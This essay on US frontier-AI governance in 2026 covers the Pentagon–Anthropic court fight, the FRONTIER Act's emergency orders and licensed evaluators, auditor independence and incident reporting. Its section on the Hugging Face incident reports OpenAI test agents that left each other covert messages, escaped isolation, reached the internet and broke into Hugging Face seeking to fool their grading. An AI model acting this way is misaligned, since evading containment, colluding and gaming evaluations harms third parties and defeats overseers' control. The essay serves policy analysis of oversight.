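Officials whom the president can fire don't always do what he wants. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, notes that soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and fewer legal protections than the president if they break it, which gives them good reasons to resist an abusive order. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* adds that Congress and the public learn about many abuses only because officials speak up. On this view, an order that needs the help of several agencies is harder to misuse, even if all their heads report to one person.

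The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a useful test because a lawsuit forced the government to produce its records. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2025 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems.

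Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had already vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance. Before 2 March, the department had not identified any supply-chain risk from the company. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging, so the expert analysis in it can't have slowed those two.

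The older records later helped Anthropic show that people whose job was to spot security risks had examined the company closely and found none. In June, too, disagreement inside the administration helped get Anthropic's models back on sale.

Fewer experienced officials are also left to object. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports that the administration has forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, and that the NSA had a politically motivated leadership purge in 2025. Separate agencies still leave separate records and sometimes argue with one another. But on this evidence they rarely stop a president who has made up his mind, and their records help most when they reach someone he can't remove, such as a judge.

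### Why two courts disagreed about Anthropic

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026. It won in California on 27 August, before Judge Rita Lin, and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, on 25 September.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
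| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No |

The disagreement about motive comes from the wording of the laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's reasons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

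Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution, since they considered largely the same events. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he feared sabotage. Soon after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models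 it had already delivered.

The D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute was the cause. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had kept doing business with it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product.

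The contract dispute gave the Pentagon a good reason to remove Claude from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit allowed, but a poor one to forbid a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing about that wider ban.

Judges also differ in how far they trust officials on security. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin had suspended the measures before her within 17 days of the filing. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's final ruling, which went against it.

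On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by mid-November. The company objects, among other things, that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to reply that the law normally requires. The majority excused this because notice and a reply would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If other courts follow that reasoning, an official who has already decided can skip these steps with little legal risk.

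### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a better procedure for frontier models. It would let the Commerce Secretary respond to an "imminent catastrophic risk" by suspending or restricting a developer's work on a model, its release or its use inside the company. This must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or help with a weapon that isn't publicly available.

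The definition of "imminent" as "present or impending" is much looser and gives a judge little help in deciding how soon the danger has to be.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order and could follow it with a final one:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding, with the facts behind it |
| Technical assessment | Optional | Compulsory only if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
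| Duration | Up to 45 days, with no repeat on the same facts | 90 days, renewable any number of times after new findings |
| Publication | Optional | Compulsory, with redactions |
| Ordinary court review | None until a final order follows | Federal district court in Washington |

Under the bill, even a provisional order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repairs that could remove the risk. This is a big improvement on the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the concern. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first or, if there was no time, explain why in writing.

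Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so it could stop a developer's next product too.

The rule about technical assessments gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods, because a Secretary who never published any would never have to carry out an assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but could ignore the advice.

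The bigger problem is the delay before a judge can intervene. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may run, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the department must hand over everything it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court has no final order to review. Under this bill, the 19-day hold on Anthropic's models could have begun and ended without ordinary judicial review.

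The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. This exception doesn't clearly cover a developer who accepts that the law is valid but argues that the Secretary used it to punish criticism, which is the claim Anthropic won in California. A judge might hear the case anyway, because courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

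When someone sues over a final order, the court must set a schedule within ten days. It could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This test is fairly lenient, because a judge upholds the Secretary's decision if it was reasonable on the evidence, even if the judge would have decided differently. The order normally stays in force during the case.

### When the judge rules

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The test resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but a court, rather than the Secretary, would decide whether a model met it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

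Anthropic would gain from such a rule, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

If a judge has to rule beforehand, the model stays available while the government collects its evidence. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days. But in AISI's tests a model typically took over a hardened network in less than a day, and officials may need longer than that to understand what a model has done. Prior court approval therefore suits unreleased models better. If developers had to announce launch dates in advance, the government could go to court before anyone outside had access.

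A judge can also rule soon after the order, as happens in emergencies under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Attorney General can start surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model at once, and the order would end after a week unless a judge extended it. The government would still have to prove its case, and the developer wouldn't have to sue. But a week off the market is costly, and officials could time an order to spoil a launch. Judges might also hesitate to put a model back on sale once officials had called it catastrophic.

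If courts act only when someone sues, the developer has to bring the case, and it may prefer to keep the government's goodwill. In June it was one of Anthropic's customers who sued over the hold. The developer also loses sales while the case continues, so officials can negotiate from a strong position even if their legal argument is weak.

Of the three rules, a short hold that needs quick approval from a judge best fits a model already on sale. It would keep most of the FRONTIER Act's speed but require the government, rather than the developer, to go to court. None of the three rules helps when officials wrongly allow a dangerous release, because there is no order for a judge to review.

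### Secret evidence and the surveillance court

Much of the evidence for an emergency order would be classified. The United States has had a court for secret evidence, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, since 1978. The Chief Justice assigns its eleven members for seven years from among federal judges with life tenure, and the president can't remove them. They decide whether the government may watch suspected spies and terrorists inside the country, and they usually hear only from the government's lawyers.

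Between 1979 and 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, so critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that these figures left out changes the court had demanded before it approved an application. He had his staff track those changes for three months, and they found substantive changes in 24.4% of cases.

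Later official figures include such changes. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, denied 26 in full and 50 in part, and modified another 391, so it refused or altered about 29%. Some modifications may have been minor. A high approval rate is also weak evidence that a court is lazy, because careful lawyers send only applications they expect to win, and judges approve almost all criminal wiretap applications too.

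The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The judges had no practical way to find these themselves, because the officials who wrote the applications controlled which facts the court saw. A secret court for AI models would also depend on inspectors general to find such errors, and a president can easily remove them, as the dismissals of 2025 showed.

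Hearing from only one side can also lead judges to misread the law. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court in New York, which had heard from both sides, ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. Congress then let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government on important new questions.

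The surveillance court has also ruled against the NSA once it had the facts. In 2011 it found part of the agency's internet surveillance unconstitutional after the government admitted that it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA had to change its procedures.

Unlike the surveillance court, a court for emergency orders on AI could hear from both sides. Someone under surveillance can't attend the hearing without learning about the surveillance, but a developer would already know that the government had blocked its model. Its lawyers and engineers could get clearances, read the classified tests and tell the judge what was wrong with them. The judge would still need a technical expert who worked for neither side, because the government would want its order upheld and the company would want to sell its model.

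## Outside evaluators as a separate source of judgement

An outside evaluator is a body, independent of both developers and government, that tests AI models or audits the companies that make them. A judge who wanted an expert from one would have few to choose from. METR, an American nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, is one of the best known. The president can replace the heads of CAISI and the NSA but can't dismiss anyone at METR.

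### What an outsider can add

A second set of tests can catch mistakes in the first if the second team doesn't just copy the first team's methods. Outsiders may also look for different things. The NSA mainly wants to know which networks a model can break into. Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether models secretly work against the people who run them. That research is more relevant to accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

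Outside evaluators also hold knowledge that the government doesn't own. In June the White House stopped CAISI from publishing just by telling it to stop. The White House has no such authority over METR, and the government generally can't classify test results that it neither produced nor controlled. A developer can still restrict an evaluator by contract. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text.

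When an evaluator can publish, other people can judge the evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause harm by automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic may still have been right, but the review let readers decide how much weight to give the survey.

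Leicht hopes that evaluators who test models better than the NSA will also weaken the case for moving oversight into intelligence agencies. The events of June only partly support this. CAISI had the skill to test Anthropic's models, yet its results apparently had little effect on the decision to block them. An agency that wants a model for its own hacking operations won't lose interest because someone else tests it better. Leicht's argument should be more persuasive to members of Congress who are deciding where to assign a new duty and don't know whom to trust.

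### How the FRONTIER Act would use evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security.

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would get companies to fix problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary could approve the applicant only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the detail about independence to later rules, which would have to make IVOs report their funding sources and check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest.

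Once hired, an IVO could ask for any records, systems and employees it reasonably needed, and a developer that refused could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells. The IVO would report at least every six months and would have to describe any limits on what it could see.

If the IVO found a serious weakness, several deadlines would follow:

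1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with recommended repairs.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

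If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. For lesser dangers, the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the recommended repairs, though Commerce's rules might add that requirement. The bill would fine a company for failing to describe its plans, but not for failing to carry them out. The IVO would have to tell the government within seven days if it found that a company's earlier promises were no longer accurate. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

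The standard IVOs would apply is also strange for technical experts, because a developer passes if its safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An evaluator that knows how to test a model for hacking ability has no special knowledge of how much the model will help medicine or the economy. A company could defend a weak safeguard by forecasting enormous benefits, and the IVO would have to judge the forecast. Congress could avoid this by asking IVOs to estimate the risk and how well the safeguards work, and letting officials who answer to voters weigh that risk against the benefits.

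The bill separately requires a yearly audit of every large developer, a group that includes companies too small to need an IVO. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. They wouldn't need a licence. The audit requirement would take effect a year after the bill became law, even if the Commerce Secretary never appointed an Under Secretary.

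### What the power to license would be worth

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for reasons including a misleading plan, lost independence, obsolete methods or a failure to do its duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important warnings easy to miss.

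Losing the licence would be the main penalty for bad work, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the job, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that a careless IVO would owe its victims nothing.

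These powers would let an Under Secretary who wanted to protect a favoured developer decide that the methods of an IVO that had criticised it were obsolete, or approve only friendly applicants. Ordinary administrative law would let an IVO challenge the decision in court, but a small organisation with one or two clients might close before it won. Commerce's rules would have to provide for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but the Under Secretary would still decide.

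Rep. Trahan's office highlights a safeguard in the bill, a yearly Government Accountability Office report on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry. The report isn't required to examine their independence from the Commerce Department. Congress could add that requirement, make the Under Secretary publish reasons for every refusal and revocation, and let an IVO keep working during an appeal unless it had leaked something dangerous.

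### Competition between evaluators

The idea of licensing private evaluators predates the bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. Dean Ball, who wrote the paper, later warned about a government monopoly on frontier AI.

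Ball wanted the private bodies to oversee companies as a whole, because developers change their models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. He also argued that a private body could help rival companies share safety research, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of breaking competition law. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since an IVO would examine a company's management and internal monitoring as well as its models. But the bill makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and protects the evaluators, rather than the developers, from lawsuits.

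Ball's version would be easier for companies to accept, but a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part. The public would also give up some right to sue in exchange for certification, which is a poor trade if the certificates prove unreliable. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems.

Fathom makes a similar case for competition. It says AI changes faster than lawmakers can write testing rules, so the government should set one standard, let rival verifiers improve their methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, so the two arguments come from closely connected sources.

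Competition among evaluators can improve tests, but it can also reward lenience. Suppose a company could quietly try three evaluators that each wrongly clear 20% of dangerous models, and use whichever approved its model. A dangerous model would pass 48.8% of the time, the same rate as when any one of three government bodies could release it. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder because the government receives each IVO's report when the developer does. But a company could still find out beforehand which IVO was easiest to please, and the bill doesn't limit how often companies may change IVOs.

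Fathom's plan to judge verifiers by results is also difficult because catastrophes are rare. A bad IVO could work for years before anything went wrong, so the Under Secretary would need to learn from smaller failures. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time, for instance to check whether another team gets the same result.

### What developers have agreed to

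While Congress considered the bill, the developers began making their own arrangements. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, privileged legal material and the design of the models.

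Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are a big change from June, when OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's work. The change also seems to have come late, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

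Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Some evaluators have fewer rights than others. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also created a middle tier for evaluators who get less access than METR but similar freedom to publish.

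OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced four narrower agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
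- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers fix what it finds.

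Apollo's terms are the best documented. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

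OpenAI also chooses which employees the Apollo team may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That will discourage employees who have something awkward to say. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

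Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. These are serious limits, though a company must be able to keep out a competitor or a spy. Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

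The six companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors would report to a committee of each company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

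A company can probably satisfy the Accord with projects it has already begun. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord. But the Accord calls for outsiders to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are effective, and several narrow studies may leave large parts of these unexamined.

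The terms differ most in who controls access and publication:

| Evaluator | Access | Developer's veto | Redaction | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff, with three exclusions | None | Narrow; METR can object publicly | METR needs no approval to publish | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Over unconfirmed remarks by staff | Confidential material | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI's stated policy is never to tie pay to results |
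| Auditors under the Accord | Each company decides | Not addressed | Not addressed | No date for finishing | The company hires them |
| Yearly auditors under the FRONTIER Act | Everything reasonably necessary | None | By the developer, with reasons | Public copy within 30 days | By the developer, but not tied to results |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Everything reasonably necessary | None | By the developer; officials can seek a review | Officials see it at once, the public within 30 days | The developer hires them; Commerce writes the conflict rules |

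The bill would give evaluators stronger rights to see evidence than either company has given them, but METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR more freedom to speak. Under the bill, the developer would publish the redacted report, and an IVO would have no stated right to dispute the redactions in public. METR has that right under its agreement, and Congress could add it to the bill.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require such audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace this requirement with its own yearly audit. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the federal audits would be due at about the same time as the Illinois ones, so developers would gain little extra time. But Illinois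 could no longer demand a stricter audit if the federal one proved weak.

### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Most professional auditors are paid by the people they audit. METR instead relies on donations from individuals, charities and public bodies, including Britain's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, and could do little work without them.

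OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and says it never ties payment to a favourable result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to do so.

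Credit ratings show how much it can matter who pays an evaluator. Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies that rated bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

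The rating agencies later gave their top rating to huge numbers of securities backed by American mortgages. A US government commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated that highly in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The fees can't explain all of this, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Evaluators of frontier models could likewise be honest and still share a wrong assumption.

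Financial auditing offers a warning about evaluators who sell other services to the companies they evaluate. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors.

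Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would be questionable under similar rules. Accenture's AI business is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it would be judging safeguards while helping Anthropic build and sell them.

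OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help if the periods are long enough.

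The best experiment on auditors' pay comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly put some factories under a new system that assigned each an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

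The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model would deceive its developer. But the FRONTIER Act already allows repeat assessments, and Congress could add the other two features by having Commerce collect fees from developers and assign licensed IVOs by lottery. With a central fund but no lottery, Commerce could reward evaluators it liked. However, there are so few evaluators that a developer might draw one that knew little about the developer's biggest risk.

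The shortage of people creates further problems. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both companies. The experts who could check METR often work for developers or did until recently. Larger fees would help evaluators compete for staff but would also make losing a client more costly.

Access may be harder to secure than money. A developer can end a voluntary arrangement or negotiate over each new request. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He has reason to be critical of OpenAI, but the published agreements are consistent with his account. Anthropic compares its evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners are government officials who have a legal right to see the records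 and whom the bank cannot remove.

### Gottheimer's objection

Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models before release, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk reports that he thinks these organisations can still help developers assess their models.

He has a point about capacity. The small team that reviewed the Hugging Face incident had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents. But civilian government offices are short of people too, and a developer that spends $10 billion on AI in three years can afford a large assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialists for parts of the work while remaining responsible for the result, so one organisation wouldn't have to employ experts in both viruses and computer networks.

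Outside evaluators can't answer some questions without security clearances. An evaluator can't judge how much a model would add to a foreign spy agency's abilities without knowing what that agency can already do. The government can clear private experts, as it does for thousands of defence contractors, but clearing them takes time. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs provides no route to a clearance, but Congress could add one with a deadline.

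Clearances also limit what evaluators can publish. An IVO could split its staff into a cleared group that checks the NSA's tests and another that never sees secrets and can write freely. Many important questions can be answered without secrets, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules or whether its monitors catch a misbehaving model.

Gottheimer's objection is therefore a good reason to keep government tests, but it does little to justify dropping outside ones. His bill would have the NSA judge a model before release, and an IVO could keep examining how the company used and changed the model afterwards.

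### How much power Congress can give them

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. The Court particularly objected to giving companies power over competitors whose interests might differ from their own.

Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the court accepted a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided on them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it used similar reasoning to uphold a private company's role in calculating charges on telephone companies, because the company answered to a federal commission. Private bodies can therefore advise, investigate and recommend, as long as officials supervise them and keep the final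 decision.

IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. They could recommend repairs and refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary, but only the Secretary could block it. A law that let an IVO block a release, with no official able to review the decision, would be much more vulnerable. Congress could require an IVO's approval before release if a government body could overrule the IVO, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that body's members too.

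Publishing an opinion is different from exercising government power, so Congress has more freedom to let IVOs do it. Congress could give every IVO the right to publish its conclusion, and to state that a developer or an official withheld evidence, without permission from either.

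## Incident reports, investigations and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators can publish only what they learn, and the first people to learn of a failure usually work for the company where it happened. If only one agency is told that a model has escaped its controls, that agency can order repairs, but it can also keep quiet to protect a favoured company or study the model's methods for its own hacking. Sending the report to people outside the agency's control as well makes it harder to bury.

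### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards and was running tens of thousands of copies as agents, which were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible by accident. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to fool the automatic grading.

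About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrongly believed that the grading would check how they had found each answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had the affected software repaired, and the tests resumed.

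Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it connected the two events and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. METR could not resolve the discrepancy because checking OpenAI's account was outside the scope of its investigation.

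### What developers must report

California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The law has four reporting triggers. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the attack arguably met parts of this definition, but that increased catastrophic risk would have been the hardest part to show. They also object that a developer must know how serious an incident was before it has to report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find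 that out.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement of harm for stolen weights and loss of control:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception | Same as SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception |
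| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

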